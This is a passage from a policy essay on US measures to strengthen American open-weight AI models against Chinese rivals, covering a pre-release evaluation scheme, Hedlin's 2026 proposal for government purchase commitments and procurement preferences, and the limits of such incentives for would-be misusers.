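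This would give outsiders a say before release, and a laboratory that skipped the evaluation would lose the protection. The scheme would also make American releases more predictable, and the Manhattan Institute considers predictability a main reason developers now choose Chinese models. But a laboratory that did not want the protection could ignore the scheme. The public would have to trust that cooperation on security did not become an agreement on prices, and the evaluators would have to judge how well a model would withstand fine-tuning by someone determined to misuse it.

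Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government promise to pay developers, on delivery, for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars. He also proposes that agencies that need to run models themselves favour secure American open models when buying AI, and suggests that the leading laboratories could sell smaller ones the right to train on their models' answers. Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would push the world towards Chinese ones without slowing China's progress.

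These ideas, like CIGNA's information centres in the 1980s, rely on offering people something useful. A well-supported American model with durable safeguards might attract hospitals, universities and foreign governments that would otherwise choose one with weaker safeguards, but someone who wants a model for fraud or hacking would have no reason to switch.
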